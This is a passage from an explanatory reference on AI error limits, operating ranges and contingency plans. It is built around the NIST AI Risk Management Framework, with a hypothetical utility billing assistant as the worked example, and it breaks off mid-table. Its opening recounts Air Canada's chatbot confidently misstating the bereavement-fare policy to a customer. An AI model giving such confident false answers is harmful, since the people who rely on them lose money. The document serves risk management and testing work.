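# Performance limits and contingency planning in AI risk management

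## What are performance boundaries and contingency plans, and what do the standard frameworks say about them?

No artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use is right every time, but organisations can keep errors tolerable with performance boundaries and contingency plans. A performance boundary sets in advance how often a system may be wrong and which tasks it may do. A contingency plan sets out who does what when the system fails. Both apply to predictive systems, which produce scores, forecasts or categories, and to generative systems, which write text or code, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in 2023 by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

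A small dispute in Canada shows what performance boundaries and contingency plans are for. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out any claim after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information on which someone relied) and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

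A rule that refund questions go to staff would have stopped that answer from reaching anyone. With a plan for wrong answers, staff would have known to pay the small sum at the first complaint, correct the chatbot, and look for other customers given the same advice.

An *error limit* is the highest rate of a given kind of error that an organisation has decided to accept. An airline might accept a clumsy greeting in one of every fifty chats with its chatbot, but want almost no false statements about money. The *operating range* is the set of tasks, users, inputs and conditions for which an organisation has approved a system. The error limit and the operating range together make up the *performance boundary*, and crossing either calls for a planned response. A chatbot can cross the boundary by making too many errors on approved tasks. It also crosses the boundary when it takes on an unapproved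 task and happens to get it right, because nobody has evidence of how long it will keep doing so.

The error limit reflects the organisation's *risk tolerance*, which is how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve its aims. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all measures against it. The *developer* is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. A single company can be both. Air Canada was the deployer regardless of who wrote the software.

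Other terms describe what happens near and beyond the boundary. *Abstention* is when a system declines to answer or act, usually so that a person can take the case. A *fallback* is the person, simpler system or procedure that takes over when an organisation restricts an AI system or switches it off. A *contingency plan* is a written plan of who does what when a system fails, misbehaves or becomes unavailable. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm or broke its limits, and a *near-miss* is one in which it almost did. If an Air Canada employee had caught the wrong advice before Moffatt bought the ticket, the error would have been a near-miss, and the airline could have learned from it without going before a tribunal.

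### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

To test conventional billing software, a programmer runs it on a chosen input and compares the output with the known correct answer. If nobody changes the code or its settings, a test that passes today will pass tomorrow. Much of software quality control depends on this assumption, but it is less reliable for AI systems for several reasons.

Most visibly, generative systems can give different outputs for the same input. A language model typically draws each next piece of a word from a weighted set of possibilities, so two customers who type the same question can get different answers. NIST reported that participants in the first workshop on its planned profile for AI and cybersecurity raised this variability as one of the obstacles to understanding AI behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question wrong 2% of the time. If a tester asks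 it ten times, the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Most testers would see a perfect score and conclude that the fault did not exist. A test of such a system estimates an error rate, so somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable before the result can be judged.

Many predictive systems do give the same output for the same input, and developers can often remove most of the randomness from a language model. But both kinds of system depend on data, and data changes. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers, that can make the system less accurate. A model that forecasts electricity demand from the habits of a town with gas boilers will become less accurate as the town installs heat pumps, even if the model's code stays the same. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework lists changing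 data first among its examples of how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. It notes that the change can be large and unexpected, and that its effects on the system can be hard to understand. The results of a test before launch are therefore valid only for a limited time, and nobody knows in advance how long.

AI errors can also be hard to notice. Conventional software often fails visibly, with a crash, an error message or an empty field, though a wrong formula in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, and a mistaken credit score looks like any other score. Moffatt could have found the error only by checking the answer against the policy page, and few people check. The customer is in the best position to catch such an error but has some reason to trust the answer. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that people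 may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and that they often see these systems as more objective than humans or more capable than general software, whether or not that is so.

Deployers often rely on tests that somebody else ran. A developer frequently does not know how its customers will use a system, and may measure risk differently from them or not disclose its methods. NIST points out that laboratory results can also differ from results in operation. A developer's accuracy figure for general questions is weak evidence of how accurately a system will answer questions about an airline's refund rules. The deployer therefore has to set a boundary for its own use and keep checking it.

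### How the NIST framework is built

The US Congress called for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page records 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. The framework is voluntary and written for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI, which partly explains why it is so general.

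NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions and sets out the desired outcomes of each. Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability, and applies across the other three. Under Map, an organisation establishes what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing, before deployment and regularly during use. Under Manage, the organisation assigns money and people to the risks it has found, and plans how to respond to incidents, recover from them and tell others about them.

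The functions are divided into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence or two long. NIST states that they are not a checklist and need not be followed in order. Organisations may adopt all or some of them, though NIST expects most users to start with Map once their Govern arrangements are in place. A companion Playbook suggests actions, which are also voluntary.

NIST does not use the phrase "performance boundary" in the Core, nor "error limit" or "operating range". The ideas are there under other names, spread over the functions, and a reader has to collect them. These fourteen subcategories bear on them most directly:

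| Concern | Subcategory | What NIST asks of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Map 1.5 | Decide its risk tolerances and write them down |
| | Map 2.2 | Document the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output |
| | Map 3.3 | Specify the scope of use that the system's capability and setting support |
| | Measure 2.4 | Monitor how the system and its components behave in production |
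| | Measure 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable, and record where that evidence stops applying |
| | Measure 2.6 | Show that the system is safe, that residual risk is within tolerance and that it can fail safely |
| Contingency | Govern 1.7 | Have a safe procedure for retiring AI systems |
| | Govern 6.2 | Prepare for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties |
| | Manage 2.3 | Respond to, and recover from, a risk that nobody knew of before |
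| | Manage 2.4 | Give named people the means to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use |
| | Manage 4.3 | Tell those affected about incidents and errors, and follow a process for recovery |
| Effects on people | Map 5.1 | Estimate the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm |
| | Map 5.2 | Assign staff and set up routines for regular feedback on the system's effects |
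| | Measure 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes |

These subcategories are more demanding when an organisation connects them than when it reads them separately. Map 1.5 produces a risk tolerance, and Measure 2.6 requires proof that the residual risk does not exceed it, so a company that skipped Map 1.5 has no limit to test against. Manage 2.4 also depends on earlier steps. It applies when performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and staff can recognise an inconsistency only if somebody recorded the intended use under Map 3.3 and the limits of the system's knowledge under Map 2.2. Without a written scope, the person on duty has to decide whether odd behaviour justifies switching the system off.

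Measure 2.6 also calls for a system to be able to fail safely when it goes beyond the limits of its knowledge. The obvious way for a chatbot to do this is to abstain and pass the customer to a person. NIST says surprisingly little about the fallback itself. The closest provision is Manage 2.1, under which an organisation considers workable alternatives that do not use AI. Its purpose is to reduce possible harm, but the same alternatives could take over when the system goes down. Govern 6.2 matters to the many deployers whose assistants run on another company's model, since that company's failures can disrupt their own service. It applies only to third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk", and each organisation decides which systems those are.

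Of the entries on people, Map 5.1 comes closest to an *impact assessment*, a structured study of how a system is likely to affect people, which an organisation makes before use and updates afterwards. NIST suggests evidence for it that does not require a live system, such as experience with AI in similar settings or public incident reports. Measure 3.3 adds complaints, which no study can collect before launch. Under Measure 3.3, Moffatt's complaint would have counted in the chatbot's performance figures.

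In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile. A profile, in NIST's usage, fits the framework to one technology, sector or setting. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, present this one as a companion for generative AI across all sectors. It describes twelve risks that generative systems create or make worse, and proposes actions against them under the framework's existing subcategories. One risk is confabulation, the confident production of false content, such as an invented refund rule. The Profile gives deployers a better list of what to measure, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of confabulation, so they still have to choose the limit. NIST prepared the Profile under an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump revoked in January 2025, but has kept it on the framework's page.

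### Who chooses the numbers

None of the 72 subcategories in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework contains a threshold. NIST describes outcomes, such as a documented risk tolerance or a system that stays within it, and leaves each organisation to set its own figures. NIST writes that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

NIST does not set a single risk limit, mainly because acceptable risk depends on the use. An error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could kill people in drug dosing, so one limit for both would be needlessly strict for the first or dangerously loose for the second. Tolerances also vary with an organisation's priorities and resources, and they shift as systems, policies and social norms change. Where a law, a regulator or a profession has already set criteria, NIST wants organisations to follow them. It does not recommend aiming for zero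 risk, because some failures will happen regardless and the attempt can draw effort away from the risks that matter most.

The difficulty of measuring AI risk also strengthens the case for leaving risk tolerance open, though NIST raises it only as a measurement problem. There is no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and people can oversimplify or game the existing measures. Even comparisons with human performance are hard to make systematically, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently. If two companies count errors in different ways, a common limit of 1% would hold them to different standards.

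Where no outside criteria exist, NIST tells organisations to "define reasonable risk tolerance", so much depends on what counts as reasonable. A company that is keen to launch can set its tolerance high, find that the residual risk falls below it, and meet that part of Measure 2.6 with a system that regularly harms people. It has an incentive to do so because it keeps the savings from automation, while the residual risk, as NIST observes, directly affects users and others. The airline saves on call centre staff, while the passenger loses several hundred dollars. NIST acknowledges that use of the framework alone will not provide the appropriate incentives.

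NIST discourages lax limits in two ways. First, it holds that where severe harms are already occurring, significant harms are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Second, under the Core, an organisation documents its tolerances and residual risks, brings in assessors who were not the system's front-line developers, and has its executives take responsibility for the decisions. This puts a lax limit on record, where a court or an insurer may later read it, and makes someone senior answerable for it.

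These help less than they might. The floor covers only grave cases, so a chatbot that misstates refund rules to a few customers a week would never trigger it. The documents can go unread, and an organisation can leave out any subcategory it finds awkward, because the framework allows it to select. The objection therefore largely stands for any organisation that faces no outside pressure. The framework is useful to a company that already wants to set a sensible limit, but it does little to restrain one that does not. A universal number from NIST would not fix this, for the reasons NIST gives. Limits for particular uses, set by regulators who know the field, are more promising, and the later section on laws and supervisors covers how far those exist.

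Certification is another possible source of pressure, but organisations can be certified against only one of the two main international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 23894 in February 2023 and ISO/IEC 42001 that December, according to the timeline in Schlenoff's keynote for an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) innovation summit. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general approach to risk management, to AI. It contains advice and no requirements, so organisations can't be certified for following it. NIST also drew on ISO 31000, so its framework and ISO/IEC 23894 share much the same idea of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation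 runs its AI work. An outside body can audit and certify that system. The auditor checks that the organisation has set criteria for acceptable risk and follows its own procedures, which is a real gain over a voluntary framework that nobody inspects. But the organisation chooses the criteria, so a company with a valid certificate can still run a chatbot with a generous error limit.

There is less guidance for agents. Schlenoff's timeline ends in February 2026, when an AI Agent Standards Initiative began and, according to that entry, no consensus standards for agents yet existed.

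### Where the revision stands

The AI RMF is due for revision. On July 23, 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 federal policy actions. One was for NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming work in slides dated March 27, 2026, and had not published a new text as of early December 2026. Version 1.0 remains in use, and NIST states on its website that a revised version is in progress.

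The ordered deletions would barely affect the guidance on boundaries and plans, because none of the fourteen subcategories in the table refers to any of the three subjects. The clearest target is Govern 3, the category on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Map 1.2 also refers to demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and running models, does not mention climate, so it may or may not be changed. NIST may change more than it has to, so a company that cites subcategory numbers in its internal policies should expect to check them again.

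NIST has started on a second profile, for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, which would deal with boundaries more directly than anything in the Core. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which NIST released on April 7, lists the requirements that infrastructure operators face: deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same input), explainability, graceful degradation (losing performance in steps under bad conditions instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation. Its examples include plant monitoring systems whose operators watch for changes that take the environment "outside verified regions of validity", in effect an operating range, and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors as they degrade.

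The profile is still a plan, and NIST had released no draft by early December. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites operators, suppliers and others to join a community of interest, which has a mailing list and a channel for informal discussion. The overview page of the responsible NIST programme, last updated on September 30, 2026, announces neither a draft of the profile nor a revised framework.

Readers who look up these pages will find "super intelligence" or "SI" where this reference says AI. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that US agencies have used these terms in documents other than statutes since an executive order of September 29, 2026, and that the legal definition of AI has not changed.

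Two newer pieces of NIST's work are relevant to the gaps in the framework, and the first concerns measurement. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which an organisation uses to build an assessment around its own objectives in four stages. NIST took comments until October 6. The method should help a deployer find out whether a system stays within a limit. Like the framework, it is tailored to each organisation, so it does not address the complaint about who sets the limit.

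Existing guidance is thinner on contingency planning. In May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which included attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST announced the resulting report on November 2 in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers gaps in preparedness and response, among other things. It identifies future work, including updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly among a model's developers, deployers and users. Until that work is done, deployers have to agree with their suppliers in advance, by contract, who will investigate if a model goes wrong and who will shut down which systems.

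## How does an organisation decide how much error is acceptable?

A board may declare a low tolerance for harm to customers, but a tester who finds 12 wrong answers in 1,000 can't tell from that declaration whether the system has passed. NIST leaves the figures to each organisation, which has to convert its tolerance into numerical limits. The organisation first lists the kinds of error the system could make, rates the severity of each, and finds out how often its current process makes the same errors. It then sets a limit for each kind of error and writes a rule for approving or refusing deployment.

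In Map 1.5, NIST asks organisations to document their risk tolerances. Its Playbook suggests setting a maximum level of risk and not deploying any system that exceeds it, or retiring the system early if it is already running. Organisations should also consider different sources of risk, such as money, safety and reputation, and match their oversight to the level of risk. Those who make the final "go/no-go" decision may listen to stakeholders, but nobody's financial or reputational stake should sway them. If the risks are too hard to map, the organisation should consider a "no-go".

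The Generative AI Profile is more direct about numbers. In action GV-1.3-002, NIST asks organisations to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and to review them when they approve a deployment. The thresholds should reflect measurements of the system's capabilities and risks, including confabulation. In a neighbouring action, NIST asks for a plan to halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk. A company that launches a chatbot only because it did well in a demonstration has not followed this guidance.

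The figures also have to reach people outside the AI team. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guideline from October, recommends that organisations feed their registers of technology risks into the risk profile of the whole enterprise, where senior leaders can see them.

### From a list of errors to a limit

A hypothetical utility company receives 10,000 billing questions a week. Its staff answer them now, but it wants an AI assistant to answer them instead. All figures for this company are made up.

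The company starts by reading past questions and complaints and listing what could go wrong. The assistant might quote the wrong tariff, promise a refund that the rules don't allow, or reveal another customer's balance. It might tell someone who depends on powered medical equipment to ignore a disconnection notice. Tests on similar work help the company rank these errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a simulated airline service desk, where the models changed bookings and issued refunds. The newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model. A utility should therefore closely examine anything that involves money.

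The utility should then rate the severity of each error by what happens to the customer and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong due date may only lead to a phone call, while a disconnection can put someone in hospital. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This scale is useful for comparing models but risky as a basis for approval, because four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. Rabanser and colleagues also keep their safety score out of the overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. The utility should therefore set separate limits for separate kinds of error.

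The utility then needs to know the error rate of its present process. It can mix staff answers with the assistant's answers to the same questions and have reviewers mark them without knowing which is which. In this example, the staff are wrong 3% of the time. European transport regulation uses a comparison of this kind, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how AI developers compare new models with human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's, so that total risk can rise gradually even though each comparison looks acceptable. The utility should record the 3% and keep it as a fixed baseline, because the same thing could happen there once its billing staff have left and it can compare a new assistant only with last year's.

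Cost gives a much looser answer than the comparison with staff. A staff answer costs $5 and an AI answer $0.10, and each wrong answer costs the company $40 in repeat calls, corrections and complaints. With staff, then, a question costs 5 + 0.03 × 40 = $6.20 on average. If the assistant is wrong at a rate *p*, a question costs 0.10 + 40*p*. The two are equal when

*p* = (5 + 0.03 × 40 − 0.10) / 40 = 15.25%.

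Counting only its own costs, the company would break even if it replaced its staff with an assistant that misinformed 1,525 customers a week, compared with 300 now. The $40 cost of an error leaves out late fees, lost time and other harms to customers. If a wrong answer also costs the customer an amount *H*, and the company counts it, the break-even error rate becomes 0.03 + 4.90 / (40 + *H*). This is 7.9% at *H* = $60 and 4% at *H* = $450. It never drops below 3%, however large the harm, because at 3% the assistant makes no more errors than the staff and is cheaper. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when harms can't be expressed in money.

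The company settles on a limit of 2% for answers that reach customers. This is stricter than any cost calculation would give, partly because an assistant that misreads a tariff can misread it for everyone who asks, whereas staff errors are scattered. The company also wants a margin because its measurements are imprecise. At the limit the assistant would give 200 wrong answers a week and cost $9,000, compared with $62,000 for staff, so the company can easily afford to be strict. The limit doesn't count wrong drafts that an employee catches or questions on which the assistant abstains.

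For dangerous errors, such as the advice about the disconnection notice, the company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 answers, which at its weekly volume still allows one dangerous answer a week. Older industries set much stricter limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that the US aviation rule allows failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators in such industries must make any risk between those limits "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle known as ALARP. The utility would do well to adopt the same approach, so that it must act at 2% but still fixes faults below that level when they are cheap to fix.

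Finally, the company should write the approval rule before anyone sees a test result. A workable rule is to launch the assistant only if tests show with 95% confidence that it meets every limit, and to have someone who is not responsible for the launch date or the savings approve it. If the assistant fails on one kind of question, the company can leave those questions to its staff and approve the assistant for the rest. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use. They also warn that companies could use good scores to justify a premature launch if they treat those scores as sufficient when they are only necessary.

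### What can a test prove?

To check the 2% limit, the company draws 1,000 questions at random from recent traffic and has staff mark the assistant's answers. Suppose they find 15 errors, a rate of 1.5%. This is below the limit, but another 1,000 questions could have given a different count. The company therefore needs to know how often a system with a true error rate above 2% would make 15 or fewer errors by chance.

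An assistant that is wrong on exactly 2% of questions makes 20 errors per 1,000 on average. By the binomial formula, it makes 12 or fewer errors in about 3.8% of 1,000-question tests and 13 or fewer in about 6.4%. Testers conventionally accept a 5% chance of passing a system whose error rate is exactly at the limit. For a 2% limit, the pass mark is therefore 12 errors, or 1.2%, the highest result that supports a claim of "below 2%" at 95% confidence.

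This caution means that some good systems fail. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% is inside the limit, yet it would fail the test almost three times in four. A bigger test helps, because with 10,000 questions the pass mark rises to about 1.75%. Repeating the test until the assistant passes does not help, because an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% has about a 32% chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. The company should fix the number of attempts when it sets the limit, and count all of them.

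Rare errors take far more tests to detect than common ones. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an *n* of roughly 3/*p*.

| Error limit | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
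| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The utility would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it meets its limit of 1 in 10,000 for dangerous errors. That is three weeks' worth of questions, and marking the answers would cost $150,000 if marking an answer costs as much as writing one. The company could spend less if it knows which questions can lead to dangerous answers. Suppose only one question in 100 concerns disconnection or safety. A limit of 1 in 10,000 over all answers is then the same as 1 in 100 among those, and about 300 tests on such questions without a failure would be enough. This works only if no other question can produce a dangerous answer. Aviation's limit of one in a billion would, by the same arithmetic, require three billion flight-hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years.

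All these figures assume that the test questions resemble the real ones and that the marking is right, and either assumption may be wrong. The airline benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so the team kept only the other 26. A perfect score on 26 tasks supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 11%, which is not enough for a company with a limit of 2%. The team also ran every task five times and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Many were also sensitive to rewording. The utility should therefore ask some questions several times and in several phrasings, but it can't count the repeats as new evidence about other questions.

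An error limit also requires somebody who can recognise an error. A billing answer can be checked against the tariff, but experts may disagree about a research plan or a piece of advice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at an exponential pace on some tasks but were weaker on those that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. For work of this kind, an organisation can limit how often reviewers reject the output, though this measure is looser than an error rate and depends on who the reviewers are.

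### Why averages hide bad results

Suppose 500 of the utility's 10,000 weekly questions are in Spanish, and the assistant is wrong on 12% of those and 1.2% of the rest. It makes 60 errors in Spanish and 114 in other languages. The overall error rate is 1.74%, so the company meets its limit. But if the staff's 3% error rate was the same for both groups, Spanish speakers got 15 wrong answers a week before the change and now get 60.

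NIST's Generative AI Profile warns that language models may perform less well in languages other than English and in certain dialects, and that people may trust them to work equally well for everyone. The groups that get worse service can then end up worse off than if the organisation had used no generative system.

A random test of 1,000 questions would include only about 50 in Spanish, which is probably too few to settle the matter. Even if all 50 answers were correct, the company could conclude only that the error rate for Spanish questions is below 5.8%. It has to deliberately collect extra questions from small groups, so that there are at least 149 for each group it wants to hold to a 2% limit. Luck becomes a problem again if the company tests many groups, because out of 20 groups with error rates exactly at the limit, one will pass on average. It makes sense to choose a few groups in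 advance, starting with those a wrong bill would harm most.

### Limits for agents

Small errors add up when a system works in steps. Suppose the utility has an agent settle disputed bills, and each bill takes 50 steps, from fetching meter readings to posting a credit. If each step goes right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60%. To keep task failures within a 2% limit, the agent can make only about one error in 2,500 steps. The utility therefore needs a limit for the whole task, because customers experience the final result, and a limit for each step, where engineers can find and fix errors.

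The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task from 60% to 95%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this compounding to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows quickly.

The acceptable error rate also affects how a deployer should read published results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of task an agent is predicted to complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Doubling the length of a task then squares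 the success rate, so 90% becomes 81%. Under this model, the length an agent can manage at 99% success is about one seventieth of its length at 50%. An agent that can manage 34-hour tasks at 50% success would meet a 2% error limit only on tasks of up to about one hour. Ord leaves open whether the model holds for other kinds of task. Human success fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their own mistakes.

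The 60% is only as reliable as its assumption that errors are independent, which researchers have found to be wrong in both directions. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models became more likely to err when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured nine models over 10,664 runs and found that in long runs accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One model solved a search task every time at two and four steps but only 13% of the time at sixteen. Mittal's models were mostly small or old and the tasks were synthetic, so the percentages don't carry over to a current agent, but short tests can probably still overstate how reliable such an agent will be on longer tasks.

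*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports more mixed results from ten models and 23,392 runs. One model succeeded on 22% of long tasks where the formula predicted 33%, while three stronger models succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks. The formula is best used for planning, because it underestimates how often an agent that notices its mistakes will succeed and overestimates this for an agent that builds on them. The company can find out which kind of agent it has only by testing it at the full length of the real task.

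Adding checks between steps is often the cheapest way to reduce errors. Mittal recommends them because a monitor that checks only the final result can't detect an error until the task has failed. If the checks catch and repair nine errors out of ten, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the disputed-bill agent's overall success rate rises from 60% to 95% without a better model. The company should put the strictest checks before steps it can't undo, such as posting a credit. Fetching a meter reading needs less checking because it can be repeated. The company should also set stricter limits for agents that work with less supervision. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

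### Error budgets

Software engineers had a similar problem long before language models. Making a website more reliable takes time away from building new features, and the people who build features tend to quarrel with the people who keep the site running. Google's reliability engineers popularised the error budget as a way to settle this. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it may be down for 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, developers can release what they like. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability.

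The billing assistant's limit of 2% allows 200 wrong answers a week, which gives a budget of 800 over four weeks. If a new version of the model causes 500 in the first week, 300 remain for the other three, and the company may still make changes. If the assistant then gives 200 wrong answers a week, the budget runs out in the middle of the third week, and the company makes only repairs until the four weeks are over. A manager who wants to try a cheaper model can check the remaining budget to see whether there is room for the experiment.

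The analogy with server downtime is imperfect. Servers log their own outages, but the utility has to estimate the number of wrong answers from a marked sample. Wrong answers also differ in severity more than minutes of downtime do, so the utility should keep dangerous errors out of the budget altogether and investigate each one. A budget can also become a target. If the budget is 2% and the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, a manager may be tempted to use cheaper checks and let errors rise to the limit, and customers would bear most of the harm.

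### Who should set the limits?

The utility set its own error limit at 2%, and it could have chosen 15%. Research on who should set such limits deals mainly with developers of the most capable models and with catastrophic harm, and it uses the term "thresholds" instead of "error limits". The conflict of interest is the same, because whoever sets the number profits if the number is lax.

Developers currently set most of these thresholds. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 and have since published frameworks listing the capabilities that would trigger a response. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the definitions largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon addresses a real concern, but nobody can enforce it consistently without a number. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*,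 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how developers word their cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect and OpenAI's on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom, in which one company's weak trigger conditions put pressure on the others to weaken theirs.

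There is a case for letting developers decide how much error is acceptable. They know their systems best, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, so a regulator would have little to draw on. As a compromise, California's law SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage, but has developers specify their own thresholds.

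Several groups of researchers want the state to decide. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other high-risk industries. Until they do, it says, developers should at least state their tolerance openly, because outsiders can currently only guess it from the safeguards a company chooses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot be left to set thresholds alone. It cites a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set them, though a third party need not be a government and the survey result doesn't show what the public wants. The favourite precedent is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic accidents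 may happen.

Aviation has a long record of accidents to count, but advanced AI does not, which limits what Anterola and colleagues can estimate. They calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm per success. This gives figures for cyberattacks, but many of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, the evidence is too thin to defend any number. They propose a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit, with every company free to be stricter. This seems the most sensible option where the evidence allows it, because it removes the reward for being the laxest and doesn't require the regulator to find the ideal figure.

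Users and the wider public have had the least say. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for public input, such as panels that bring different interests together. Practice can fall far short of these proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it defined its risk tolerance, having found no sign that it had asked the public or regulators what level of risk they would accept. Rating the severity of errors is the natural place to involve customers. Few could say whether 12 errors in 1,000 is a pass, but they know what a wrong bill costs them, and the utility's $40 figure leaves that cost out.

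Lack of evidence is a weaker excuse for everyday uses such as billing, because regulators can count complaints, refunds and disconnections. They may not need to pick an error rate, because if they made the utility repay every loss that a wrong answer caused, the company's own break-even rate would fall from 15.25% towards 3%. That would work only for losses that customers notice and can trace to the answer.

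## Where may a system be used, and can it tell when a case falls outside that range?

If the utility company's assistant meets the 2% limit on billing questions, the company still doesn't know how it would handle a request for help with a tax return. The company therefore needs a written operating range and a way to detect questions that fall outside it or are too hard for the assistant. Writing the range is mostly paperwork, but detecting those questions is a statistical problem, and language models have a mixed record at it.

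### Writing down the range

Besides the approved tasks, users, inputs and conditions, a written operating range names the languages it covers and the uses it excludes. For an agent it also lists permitted tools, spending caps and actions that need a person's approval. The utility might write the following for its billing assistant and for the agent that settles disputed bills (all entries are invented):

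| Entry | Billing assistant | Agent for disputed bills |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about bills, tariffs and due dates | Check a disputed bill and correct it |
| Users | Household customers who have logged in | Billing staff |
| Inputs | Typed text | Bills, meter readings, customers' letters |
| Languages | English; Spanish once it passes its own test | English |
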